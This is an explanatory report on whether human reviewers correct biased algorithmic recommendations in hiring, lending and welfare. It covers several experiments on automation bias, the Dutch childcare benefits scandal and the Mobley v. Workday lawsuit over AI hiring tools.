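Without AI, or with a neutral AI, participants chose the two groups at similar rates. When the AI was severely biased, between 85 and 91 percent of shortlists favored the same group as the AI. With moderate bias, participants' choices came close to the AI's rate, although some of the differences from the unbiased rounds were not statistically significant.

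The AI recommended only two people and participants had to pick three, so even those who followed it completely had to add someone from the other group. The 90 percent figure therefore does not mean that 90 percent of the chosen candidates were White. If 90 percent of shortlists have a White majority, about 95 percent of White candidates and 55 percent of the others get an interview. The ratio of these selection rates is 0.58, the same as on the invented recruiter's final shortlist and well below four-fifths. If every participant had followed the AI, the ratio would have been 0.50.

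The study's design made it easy to defer to the AI. The four suitable candidates were about equally good, so participants could follow the AI without choosing a visibly worse candidate, and no single shortlist looked wrong. Participants were also members of an online panel with nothing at stake. But real recruiters also often have more qualified applicants than places, and participants' hiring experience made no detectable difference to their choices.

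Participants' opinions of the AI poorly predicted whether they followed it. About half rated its recommendations as good. When the AI severely favoured non-White candidates, even people who rated its recommendations as poor were 45 percentage points less likely to choose a mostly White shortlist for a high-status job than when there was no AI.

People who said the recommendations were unimportant were harder to sway when severe bias matched a familiar stereotype, such as favouring White candidates for high-status jobs. Their choices then shifted by only about 4 points, compared with about 49 when the bias ran against the stereotype. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the familiar kind of bias is easier to recognise. Some participants may also have noticed the unfamiliar kind and willingly followed it. This part of the analysis was exploratory, but it is a reason to doubt that teaching reviewers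 about common stereotypes would prepare them for a system with an unusual bias.

### A test of unconscious bias

Wilson and colleagues also tested a possible remedy. Some participants took an implicit association test before screening the résumés, and the rest took it afterwards. In this test, people sort words or pictures as fast as they can, and researchers infer from their speed how closely they associate, for example, being White with having high status. Employers already use such tests in unconscious bias training.

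Taking the test first made choices less stereotypical by about 13 percentage points. For high-status jobs, for example, participants chose Black and Hispanic candidates more often. The evidence is fairly weak. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was, and participants' scores on the test did not predict their choices.

The test may also be inadequate preparation for reviewers. It seems to have changed which candidates people preferred, but Wilson and colleagues do not report a significant reduction in the AI's influence on their choices. A reviewer could become less inclined to stereotype and still follow a biased recommendation.

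### Professionals who seldom deferred

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre found much less deference in a larger experiment with people who hire and lend for a living. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues described the experiment in a 2024 conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, and the EU Policy Lab summarised it on the Commission's site in *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025).

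In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources (HR) and banking professionals, half in Germany and half in Italy, each made 12 choices between two applicants. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to repay. The HR professionals earned more if the person they hired had solved more sums correctly, and the bankers earned more if their borrower had repaid more.

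Of these professionals, 460 had no AI and 474 had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The remaining 477 had a "generic" AI that used both, strongly favouring men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. Both AIs graded each applicant overall and on individual characteristics such as education and income. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had and warned the generic group that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

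Even when the AI strongly preferred one applicant, participants chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, barely more than the 50 percent expected by chance. The rate was about the same for the fair AI and the discriminatory one. The EU Policy Lab's summary correctly emphasises that people were just as likely to follow either kind, but this could give the impression that they usually followed both.

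The HR professionals' overrides did not improve their choices. According to the full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, the people they hired averaged 59 or 60 correct sums with or without AI, no better than a random choice. Applicants recommended by the generic AI averaged 65, and those recommended by the fair AI 61. The AI's advantage is probably overstated, because the researchers had trained it on these same applicants. Even so, the professionals showed no special skill at spotting its mistakes.

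Recommendations can change who gets hired even when people usually treat them as little better than chance. Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women and Germans. The preference for women disappeared with the fair AI, and Italians became less likely to be chosen with the generic AI. The generic AI's effect on women is less certain. The conference paper describes a switch to discrimination against women, while the more detailed analysis in the full report finds that the overall preference for women shrank and was reversed only among male professionals.

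Participants rated the two AIs as equally fair, even though they had read what each one did. Those who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it than other participants. An employer who wants to know whether reviewers defer to its software would therefore have to compare their decisions with the software's recommendations, because asking the reviewers would reveal little.

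### When the reviewer has preferences of her own

Selective adherence means following advice when it confirms what one already thinks, and it is easy to confuse with simply having a preference. The table shows three invented reviewers who choose between a man and an equally qualified woman. Fair software recommends the man half the time, and biased software recommends him 80 percent of the time.

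| Invented reviewer | Accepts when software recommends the man | Accepts when software recommends the woman | Men chosen with fair software | Men chosen with biased software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defers to the software | 95% | 95% | 50% | 77% |
| Follows it selectively | 95% | 60% | 68% | 84% |
| Ignores it and prefers men | 70% | 30% | 70% | 70% |

The selective reviewer increases bias in the final decisions, whether or not the software is biased. The reviewer who ignores the software also agrees with far more of its recommendations for men than for women, so her record looks selective. A researcher can tell the two apart only by knowing what each would have chosen without advice.

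The Commission's experiment allows that comparison, because some of the professionals had no AI. Before making any choices, all participants stated which kinds of applicant they preferred. These preferences influenced their decisions about as strongly with either AI as without one. This is some evidence against the worry that software gives people an excuse to act on their prejudices more.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude in the conference paper that professionals followed the generic AI more often when it shared their preferences. This could happen even if they weren't following it selectively, since someone who prefers men will often agree with an AI that prefers men. The AI's preference for men influenced male professionals more than female ones, which is stronger evidence of selective following. The full report contradicts itself on nationality, describing a larger effect among Italians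 in one passage and among Germans in another.

Prejudice can also affect whether a reviewer notices bias. In *Michael is better than Mehmet* (2024), Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach gave people biased hiring recommendations about German and Turkish candidates. Participants with more negative attitudes towards the candidates were more likely to miss the bias. Wilson and colleagues report that the experiment had 260 participants and that people relied less on the recommendations once they noticed the bias. Prejudiced reviewers may therefore be more likely to keep relying on biased recommendations. They may do so without intending to discriminate, because a list with few Turkish names may look normal to them.

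When the software is fair, the reviewer's preferences can only make decisions less fair. The Commission's fair AI did not grade applicants by nationality, but German professionals who used it still favoured Germans. Kaya and Bogers describe earlier research in which people chose from lists that software had balanced by gender. The balanced lists reduced gender bias in some professions, but bias persisted in others where people had strong preferences.

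*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) reviews similar evidence from the public sector. Algorithmic advice can make people's predictions more accurate, but people usually misjudge when to depart from it, as did the students in Zurich who changed good estimates as readily as bad ones. People have also shown racial bias in how they use the advice. Police officers have followed incorrect advice that they were free to reject, and American judges regularly depart from algorithms' advice, usually for the worse.

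Interviews with 13 participants in the Commission's study, and workshops with seven, suggest why professionals might not see overriding an AI as a way to prevent discrimination. The professionals thought they could judge individual cases better than an AI, especially qualities such as how someone comes across in an interview. But they saw their job as representing their employer and were reluctant to challenge its guidelines. They also complained that nobody had told them when they should override the AI or whether their decisions had turned out well.

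These were volunteers from a much larger sample, so their views may not be typical. Still, a reviewer who overrides recommendations to serve the employer's interests may leave a biased one alone if it seems good for business. If that is common, an override button alone does little for the people the software disadvantages.

### Recruiters who improved on the software

The best evidence that reviewers can help comes from real recruiting. Kaya and Bogers analysed 58,765 vacancies that recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, handled between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, an AI first showed the recruiter a list of 100 recommended candidates. She could use or skip the list, and could then search the portal's database herself before deciding whom to contact.

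The researchers divided women's selection rate by men's, counting everyone whose CV was online that month. For the AI alone, they calculated the rates as if the portal had automatically contacted the candidates at the top of its list.

| How candidates were selected | Ratio of women's rate to men's |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the recommendations | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who used the recommendations, overall | 0.85 |
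| Their choices from the AI's list | 0.79 |
| Their choices from later searches | 0.88 |

Recruiters improved on the AI's lists. For the vacancies where they used the recommendations, the AI's top candidates had a ratio of 0.71, and the candidates recruiters chose from the same lists had a ratio of 0.79. The comparison is convincing because both ratios come from the same vacancies and available candidates.

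The recruiters achieved this without seeing candidates' names, photos or gender, which Jobindex hides, so they are unlikely to have done it by counting women, although work histories may hint at gender. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the recruiters did it by paying closer attention to candidates. When recruiters used the recommendations, the ratio was 0.73 for the candidates they viewed, 0.78 for those whose details they opened and 0.85 for those they contacted. The AI may have learned its preference for men from the years when recruiters could still see names and photos. If so, hiding those details gave recruiters a chance to correct a bias that recruiters had contributed to.

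The finding that people and AI together did better than people alone is less secure, because recruiters weren't randomly assigned to use the recommendations. They decided for each vacancy, partly based on the industry and how difficult the vacancy looked. The published averages imply that the AI's top candidates had a ratio of roughly 0.68 for vacancies where recruiters skipped its list, compared with 0.71 where they used it. The two sets of vacancies therefore differed by about 0.03 before recruiters did anything, which is most of the 0.04 by which the combination beat recruiters working alone.

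The ratio also does not account for qualifications. A month with many vacancies for electricians would lower it even if every recruiter were fair, because most electricians are men. This makes it hard to say how much of the remaining gap is due to bias, but it does not undermine the comparison between the AI's lists and the recruiters' choices from them.

### Borrowers labelled Purple and Orange

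People can also learn to work around a biased system, at least when they find out how their decisions turned out. In *Human-Machine Collaborative Decision-making in Organizations* (2021), Luong, Kumar and Lang describe an experiment in which 63 American business students played loan officers. In each of ten rounds, the students approved or rejected ten real past loan applications, saw an AI's predictions and then could change their decisions. After each round, they learned how all ten loans had performed. They gained 20 cents for each correct decision and lost 40 cents for each bad loan they approved.

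The researchers randomly labelled half the borrowers Purple and half Orange, so the students would have no existing feelings about either group. The biased AI rejected 60 percent of good Purple loans but 20 percent of good Orange ones. It approved 20 percent of bad Purple loans and 60 percent of bad Orange ones. The unbiased AI rejected 20 percent of good loans and approved 20 percent of bad ones in both groups.

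Compared with the unbiased AI, the biased AI widened the gap between Purple and Orange borrowers in students' decisions by 8 percentage points for wrongful rejections and 10 points for wrongful approvals. The biased AI's own gap was 40 points on both measures, so only about a fifth to a quarter of its bias reached the final decisions.

Over time, the students came to outperform the biased AI. In the last five rounds, their decisions earned the imaginary bank about $4,500 more per round than the AI's predictions would have. Some of this difference may be due to which loans came up late in the experiment, but the students also treated the two groups more equally than the AI did, especially in those later rounds.

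Students with the unbiased AI also improved, but in the last five rounds they still earned the bank about $2,400 less per round than the AI would have alone. Reviewers therefore helped when the AI was biased but did harm when it wasn't. A bank would need to know whether its AI was biased before deciding whether to add a reviewer, and if it knew of a bias, it could also try to fix it.

The students seem to have adapted without identifying the bias. When asked whether the AI had treated all applicants equally, those with the biased AI rated it 4.8 out of 7 and those with the unbiased AI rated it 5.1, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But those with the biased AI trusted it significantly less. They had probably noticed that it was often wrong, since its overall accuracy was 60 percent and the unbiased AI's was 80 percent. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of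 bias from the effect of inaccuracy.

### Why some reviewers catch what others miss

The difference in tasks probably explains much of why Wilson and colleagues and the Joint Research Centre got different results. Wilson and colleagues' participants read five résumés in four minutes, which is hard work, so relying on the AI could save them effort. The European professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study compared two applicants on six facts, which takes a few seconds, so the AI saved them little. According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), earlier research suggests that complex tasks and time pressure can increase people's reliance on software. The European applicants also differed in education, income and age, which gave the professionals reasons to prefer one of them. Wilson and colleagues had deliberately removed such reasons.

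These explanations are plausible but untested, because the two experiments also differed in country, kind of bias and type of participant. If the explanations are right, automation bias will be worst where people have too many applications to read, which is also where employers have most to gain from software.

Being told about bias seems to help less than noticing it. The Commission's researchers told participants that the generic AI could lead them to discriminate, and the participants followed it as often as the fair AI. However, they followed both so little that a warning could not have reduced their reliance much. Participants in the experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach relied less on the recommendations after noticing the bias, but those who noticed it may have been less trusting to begin with.

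Reviewers may also be more careful when they know they will have to answer for a decision. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites research in which this kind of accountability reduced automation bias, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accountability among the factors that affect how strong automation bias is. The prospect of blame might therefore help reviewers correct biased recommendations, provided they have a way to detect the bias.

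The students in the loan study could learn from feedback, but their feedback was much better than a real loan officer's. They learned whether the people they rejected would have repaid, which a bank never finds out. The students were also paid for being accurate about both groups. A manager whose bonus depends only on avoiding bad loans would gain nothing by approving more good Purple borrowers.

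Good software can also make reviewers less attentive. Kaya and Bogers describe research by Dell'Acqua on recruiters who used AI of varying quality. Experienced recruiters benefited from a lower-quality AI, but did worse than inexperienced ones when the AI was better, apparently because they stopped paying attention. The biased AI in the loan experiment was wrong four times out of ten, which gave the students plenty of reason to be suspicious, but employers are unlikely to keep software that inaccurate.

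A more realistic system might be right about 95 percent of majority applicants and 75 percent of minority applicants. If a reviewer checks 1,000 files, 100 of them from minority applicants, the system will be right 93 percent of the time, with 45 mistakes about majority applicants and 25 about minority applicants. Even a reviewer who caught every mistake would see more that affected the majority, and could reasonably conclude that the system had no problem with minorities. She would discover that it makes mistakes about minority applicants at five times the rate only if somebody gave her the error rates for each group.

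## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

A computer model chose which childcare benefit applications caseworkers at the Dutch tax authority would check, and nobody told the caseworkers why it had chosen a particular one. Many parents ended up owing the state tens of thousands of euros, often over minor mistakes, and the harm fell disproportionately on people with low incomes or an immigrant background. The algorithm did discriminate, but it was only one part of what went wrong, although some accounts treat the scandal as the story of a racist algorithm.

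The Dutch state covers part of the cost of registered childcare for parents who work or study. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), parents with low incomes can get up to 96 percent of their costs covered, and those with high incomes about a third. The benefits office, Dienst Toeslagen, which was then part of the tax authority, pays in advance and calculates the final amount later, so parents may have to repay some of it. Paying before the final calculation also makes fraud easier. From 2011 the government focused increasingly on catching fraud, especially after a criminal gang brought people from Bulgaria to the Netherlands and claimed benefits in their names.

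### How the model scored applications

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, investigated the model and published its findings in July 2020 in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. The model was trained on past applications that the office had classed as correct or incorrect. It compared each new application, or change to an existing one, with those examples on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare centre. Each indicator carried points, and the points together produced a risk score between 0 and 1.

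The office ran the model every month from April 2013 to November 2019. It approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent the highest-scoring ones to caseworkers. The data protection authority describes both a list of the top 100 and a rule that caseworkers should in principle check everything scoring above 0.8. The second description fits the totals better, because caseworkers received about 26,000 childcare applications from the model over those 80 months, or about 325 a month.

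One indicator was whether the applicant was Dutch. In the scoring table for May 2018, the two possible values were nine points apart. The office's director told investigators that not being Dutch raised the risk score but could not produce a high score by itself. The model did not distinguish between other nationalities, and it counted people with dual nationality as Dutch. The tax authority said it had used the indicator since 2013, though the surviving records go back only to March 2016. It dropped the indicator in October 2018 because nationality no longer helped predict errors.

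The benefits office had a legitimate reason to ask about nationality, since foreign parents qualify only if they live in the country lawfully. But the model had no indicator for lawful residence. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens concluded that the office's use of nationality was unlawful because it could have used less intrusive information. It also found the practice discriminatory because the unequal treatment was out of proportion to its purpose.

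The government has been inconsistent about this. In the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter to the lower house of parliament, the state secretary for finance recalled endorsing the authority's conclusions in July 2020. Yet in August 2021 the government told Amnesty that taking citizenship into account did not mean using nationality as a risk factor. Amnesty rightly rejected this argument, because asking whether someone is Dutch is asking about nationality.

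### What the caseworker knew and could do

Caseworkers, not the model, always decided who got the benefit, according to Dienst Toeslagen's *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), a study of how the office handled the selected applications. Caseworkers could check a file without contacting the parent, or they could telephone, ask for documents or invite the parent to a service desk. They could then approve the application, change the amount or stop the benefit.

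She could also flag the parent for "deviating treatment", which sent every later application or change to a caseworker. The guidelines were unclear about when to do this, so she had to use her own judgement. Amnesty says caseworkers could also label a parent a fraudster, however small the mistake.

The caseworker had real power over the individual file, but the tax authority told investigators that she "does not know why the system selects a case". She could not tell which scores rested partly on nationality, so she could not discount them. She also saw only the applications that the model had selected, which made it hard to notice whose applications were not selected.

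The caseworker could, however, see the applicant's nationality in the office's main computer system. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens concluded that caseworkers looked at it during their reviews. Dienst Toeslagen later found no mention of nationality in the 2,400 files it examined, and concluded that nationality had played no role in them. The lack of any mention is weak evidence, because a caseworker who was harder on foreign applicants would probably not have recorded it.

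The sources also disagree about what happened while a parent waited. Amnesty describes an immediate suspension of benefits and cites the data protection authority's report, but that report describes a delay in paying the new amount. Dienst Toeslagen likewise says new applicants had to wait for their first payment, while existing recipients kept getting their old amount until the caseworker finished. For a parent who had just started paying for childcare, even a delay could be serious.

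Caseworkers reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70 percent of the applications that the model selected. Automation bias may have contributed, but its effect cannot be measured from this figure, because many of the applications probably did contain mistakes and strict rules allowed caseworkers to act on small ones. Caseworkers' decisions could also have affected the model, which learned from applications that the office had classed as incorrect. If caseworkers were unfairly strict with some groups, the model could have learned to select more people from those groups.

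### Small mistakes and large debts

Amnesty explains that, under the rules, the tax authority could reclaim everything it had paid a parent and stop all future benefits if a childcare contract was missing a signature, or if the parent paid their own contribution late or only in part.

Suppose two families each spend €15,000 a year on childcare, and each fails to prove that it paid the last €100 of its own contribution. A low-income family reimbursed at 96 percent would have to repay €14,400, while a high-income family reimbursed at a third would have to repay €5,000. The poorer family would owe almost three times as much for the same mistake, whether a model, a caseworker or chance had led to the check.

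A second rule made these debts harder to pay. If the office had labelled parents as fraudsters and they owed more than €3,000, it automatically recorded "deliberate intent or gross negligence", without checking whether either was true. Those parents could no longer repay in instalments. Dienst Toeslagen counted 3,085 such labels among the 26,054 childcare applications that the model selected, or about 12 percent. The office used the threshold to speed up decisions on thousands of requests for payment plans.

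Management targets also gave the tax authority a reason to reclaim as much money as possible, even if the accusations of fraud were wrong. Drawing on the 2020 parliamentary inquiry, Amnesty reports that the authority had to show that its new anti-fraud methods paid for themselves by recovering enough money from alleged fraudsters.

Parents could go to court, but for years the courts gave them little protection. The Council of State, the highest court in benefit cases, accepted the all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019. Dienst Toeslagen acknowledges that it applied the law strictly until the end of that year.

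Officials also discriminated without the model. A separate team looked for organised fraud, often involving childcare agencies, and searched the office's databases by nationality. After a warning about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, officials investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. Amnesty also reports that officials manually selected families with Caribbean roots and called them an "Antillean nest".

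### How much the model contributed

Dienst Toeslagen's study offers a partial test by comparing 600 childcare applications that the model selected with 600 that the office had selected only because the parent received a large benefit.

| What happened | Selected by the model | Selected for a large benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Office asked for information by letter | 75% | 83% |
| Office sent a reminder if the reply was missing or incomplete | 32% | 7% |
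| Office telephoned the parent or a third party | 16% | 13% |
| Caseworker flagged the parent for future checks | 39% | 31% |
| Parent's objection or request for revision succeeded, if made | 69% | 63% |
| Office later recognised the parent as a victim of the scandal | 29% | 29% |

The last row leaves out 100 applications in each group that the researchers had chosen because the parents were recognised victims.

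Caseworkers treated the two groups much alike, and both fared badly. Most parents who didn't send a full reply got no reminder. In some procedures the office stopped the benefit on the day it sent the reminder, although the law required it to wait until the deadline had passed. In both groups, more than six in ten of the parents who challenged a decision succeeded.

The office was investigating itself, although two outside professors checked the design and results. Its researchers did not assess whether individual decisions were right. They also picked equal numbers of applications from each outcome, such as a stopped, reduced or unchanged benefit, so the study cannot show whether applications chosen by the model were more likely to end in a cut.

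The model could still be discriminatory even if everyone it selected was then treated equally. If checks were likely to be harsh for anyone, being checked more often because of nationality was itself a harm. An official analysis in 2022 found that another indicator, "age-BSN" (BSN is the Dutch citizen service number), also had a discriminatory effect. The people the model selected were often single, on low incomes and without Dutch nationality.

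Still, most victims must have come to the office's attention in some way other than through the model. The model selected just over 80,000 people for checks on childcare or rent benefits. The government had recognised only about 5,500 of them as victims by January 2024, but 19,000 parents had already received compensation by June 2021.

Amnesty has been inconsistent about how much to blame the algorithm. Its press release, *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), attributes the false accusations against tens of thousands of parents to the algorithm. The full report is more careful, calling the model "a small but important and underreported aspect" of the scandal and not attributing all the harm to discrimination.

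The office said it used the model to look for errors, but Amnesty considered this a form of fraud detection because the office's own policy documents linked the two. A second parliamentary inquiry, which reported in 2024, found that the office had confused the risk of error with the risk of fraud. This confusion probably mattered a great deal, because a score meant to find parents who needed help with a form could instead make them look dishonest.

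### How the blame moved

The tax authority first blamed the parents, treating them as fraudsters and often refusing to explain which document was missing or what they had got wrong. In 2017 the National Ombudsman concluded that the benefits office had been disproportionately harsh, which shifted attention from the parents to the office.

The office still controlled most of the evidence. In July 2017 the tax authority told the data protection authority that it did not use nationality to select parents for extra checks. In April 2019 the office's director admitted that this statement had been incorrect or incomplete. In the meantime, parents could hardly have challenged a nationality indicator they had no way of knowing about.

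In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), which criticised parliament and the administrative courts as well as ministers and the tax authority. The whole cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021. The cabinet also admitted that parents with a foreign or second nationality had been more likely to face investigation. The resignation had limited consequences for those at the top, since an election was due in March anyway. The prime minister, Mark Rutte, stayed on as caretaker and then led the next cabinet.

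No criminal case followed against the tax authority. The newspaper *Trouw*, cited by Amnesty, reported on 7 January 2021 that prosecutors would not open an investigation. In December 2021 the data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data. In April 2022 it fined the tax authority another €3.7 million over a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters, and both fines were paid with public money.

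According to Dienst Toeslagen's summary, the 2024 inquiry found that the model had no statistically relevant risk indicators and no correction for bias, and that its use had led to unequal treatment and stigma.

The caseworkers did not become a moral crumple zone, since none of these findings placed the main blame on them. Blame fell instead on the office, the cabinet and the state, and became less personal at each higher level. Identifiable people set the recovery targets, chose the indicators and approved the €3,000 threshold, so the journalist Jesse Frederik overstated the case when he wrote, in a headline that Amnesty also cites, of tens of thousands of victims and no perpetrators. But these people were hard to blame individually because each had contributed only part of the harm.

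### Victims and compensation in 2026

Nobody knows exactly how many families the scandal harmed. About 69,600 parents had asked for recognition as victims by the deadline at the end of 2023, but not all of them qualified. In the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), the government defines victims as parents, their children, former partners and bereaved relatives who suffered "unprecedented injustice" through its actions. This definition covers far more than discrimination by the model.

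The number of officially recognised victims may be too high. In June 2026 the newspaper *NRC*, citing seven people close to the assessments, reported that the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. According to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026), senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings, and the errors delayed help for real victims. The ministry did not explicitly deny the finding, but said it could not confirm a number without reassessing every file. It does not plan to reclaim the compensation.

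Each recognised parent receives at least €30,000, and about 60 percent received exactly that amount after a full assessment. The government has budgeted €11.3 billion for the compensation programme over several years. It has finished nearly all the full assessments, but parents with larger losses can claim more, and many of them are still waiting. To speed up these claims, it has introduced standard amounts for most types of additional loss and individual calculations for complicated cases, according to a letter published by the Tweede Kamer (2026).

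Stichting Gelijkwaardig Herstel, one of the organisations handling these claims, completes about 300 a month. It would need to complete at least 675 a month to make every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). Sandra Palmen, the state secretary in charge, was a lawyer at the benefits office in 2017, when she wrote a memo advising it to compensate a group of wrongly treated parents. Her superiors did not act on the memo.

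On 25 November 2026, a court in The Hague also held the Dutch state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent, according to the parliamentary questions *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026).

### The effect on public trust

It is hard to tell how much the scandal reduced trust in the Dutch government. The cabinet fell during the Covid-19 pandemic and shortly before an election, so a change in national surveys could have several causes. Reports of lost trust among the affected families include a 2020 radio report about their children, which Amnesty cites. In the Dutch survey by Alon-Barkat and colleagues, people held public bodies just as responsible for an algorithm's discrimination as for a human's. This may partly reflect what the Dutch public had learned from the scandal, but the survey measured responsibility rather than trust.

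A better measure would be whether eligible parents still claim the benefit. A parent who has seen others repay years of support over a missing signature has good reason not to rely on an advance from the state, even if she blames no individual official.

Dienst Toeslagen stopped using the model for good in July 2020 and says it now aims for decisions that are fair as well as lawful. It is testing a new selection model for rent benefits and promises that a person will always assess the applications such models select, but caseworkers also did that under the old model. Parents would have more reason to trust the new one if caseworkers could see why it had selected an application and were free to forgive a small mistake.

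## Mobley v. Workday

The Dutch benefits office ran the model and employed the caseworkers, so the state had to answer for both. In American hiring, the software often comes from a vendor, while the recruiters work for the employer. *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal lawsuit in California, tests whether rejected applicants can hold the vendor liable. As of December 2026, no court has found that Workday's tools discriminated against anyone.

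### A hundred rejections

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's hiring platform and been rejected every time. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) sets out his allegations. He applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m. Hewlett Packard rejected him for a job whose requirements, he says, matched the contract work he was already doing there.

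Mobley claims that Workday's tools learned from biased data and could infer his race and age from details such as his college and his graduation in 1995. Some employers also required a Workday-branded assessment or personality test, and he argues that people with depression tend to do worse on these.

Workday replies that its customers make the decisions. It told HR Dive (2026) that its products help customers handle growing numbers of applicants "with a focus on human decision-making". That is hard to reconcile with its website, which advertised "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward" as a way to hire faster. Workday also said that its AI recruiting tools are not trained to use or identify race, age or disability. This does not rule out bias, since Amazon's abandoned program penalised the names of women's colleges.

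Mobley's rejections are suggestive but prove little by themselves. If a qualified applicant normally had a 5 percent chance of getting past screening, 100 rejections in a row would happen by chance less than 1 percent of the time. If the chance were 2 percent, it would happen about 13 percent of the time. Millions of people apply through Workday, so some are bound to have records like his. A rejection in the middle of the night suggests automation, but the employer may have written the rule that triggered it.

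### Why a vendor could count as an employer

Workday asked the court to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes the factual allegations are true and decides only whether they plausibly describe a violation of the law. Judge Rita Lin's order of July 12, 2024 is therefore about what Workday could be liable for if Mobley is right about the software.

Mobley sued under Title VII, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA) and the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), among other laws. These three laws apply to employers and employment agencies, and Workday argued that it was neither. But the three laws define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Lin reasoned that if an employer hands over one of its traditional functions, such as hiring, to another company, that company can be liable as its agent. Lin found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers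 did this by letting Workday's tools reject some candidates and recommend others.

Workday objected that *Miller v. Maxwell's International*, a 1993 appeals court decision, had ruled out separate liability for agents. Lin found that Workday had raised this objection too late and that it was also wrong, because *Miller* concerned individual supervisors. At the hearing, she had tested Workday's position with a hypothetical vendor whose tool secretly screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college. Workday's lawyer acknowledged that an employer who didn't know about the filter could not be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin noted that if the vendor could not be liable either, apparently nobody would be.

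Lin closed this legal responsibility gap by treating software and people alike. She wrote that nothing in the laws or earlier cases distinguishes between delegating a function to an automated agent and to a human one. Courts had looked at which function the employer delegated, not how the agent carried it out. In one case, an outside administrator had used mortality tables that gave men higher retirement benefits than women. If Workday were right, the administrator could have escaped liability by selling the employer a program that did the same calculation.

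This does not make every software company an agent. An employer could use a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birth date and discard everyone over 40, but the spreadsheet's maker would have no part in choosing whom to hire. Lin contrasted this with Workday's software, which allegedly takes part in the decision. Much of the case depends on which description fits Workday's tools. A program that only applies an employer's rules resembles the spreadsheet, while one that ranks people by patterns it has learned looks more like an outside recruiter.

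Mobley's claim that Workday was an employment agency failed. An agency has to "procure" workers, which means finding candidates for employers. Mobley had found the jobs himself, often through sites such as LinkedIn, and encountered Workday only when he applied.

### Unequal effects without intent

Lin also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. Mobley argued that Workday knew its tools had discriminatory effects, but under binding case law, knowing about an effect does not amount to intending it. She allowed him to ask the court to restore these claims if evidence of intent emerged.

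The disparate-impact claims survived because they require no such evidence. Mobley had to identify a specific employment practice, a significant disparity affecting a protected group, and a causal link between them. The practice was using Workday's algorithms to screen applicants. For the disparity, Lin relied on Mobley's rejections across many employers and industries, which she compared to one company rejecting 100 qualified applicants like him. For causation, she pointed to the number and timing of the rejections, his allegations about biased training data, and research on biased algorithms.

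In the AeonTech experiments, a biased algorithm caused less outrage than a biased person, largely because it seemed less prejudiced. But a lack of prejudice is no defence to a disparate impact claim, so a vendor could attract little public anger and still owe damages to many people.

### From one applicant to thousands

Mobley next asked to notify other applicants over 40 so that they could join his age claim. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) allowed this on May 16. People have to opt in to a collective action, and preliminary certification only lets the plaintiffs send notices. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) rightly described the standard for preliminary certification as a low bar.

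Workday argued that nobody could belong to the group because its software does not recommend applicants. But one tool, Candidate Skills Match, compares an application with the job posting and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Lin thought a "low" result could count as denying someone a recommendation, even if the software could not reject anyone by itself. An applicant belongs to the group only if Workday's AI produced a result that did not recommend hiring them, and that result either reached the employer or led to an automatic rejection.

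Workday also pointed out that employers can switch the AI features off or ignore them. Lin replied that the group already left out people whose applications the AI had not assessed. How much weight each employer gave the results did not matter at this stage, because the alleged injury was having to compete on unequal terms. On this reasoning, a score can do harm even if the recruiter is free to ignore it. The experiment by Wilson and colleagues supports that, since participants mostly followed a severely biased AI's recommendations even though they were free to reject them. A claim for damages is harder to make, because an unqualified applicant may not have lost anything.

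### The evidence and the arguments in 2026

Judge Lin held in March 2026 that job applicants, not only employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the ADEA. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held the opposite, but in July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

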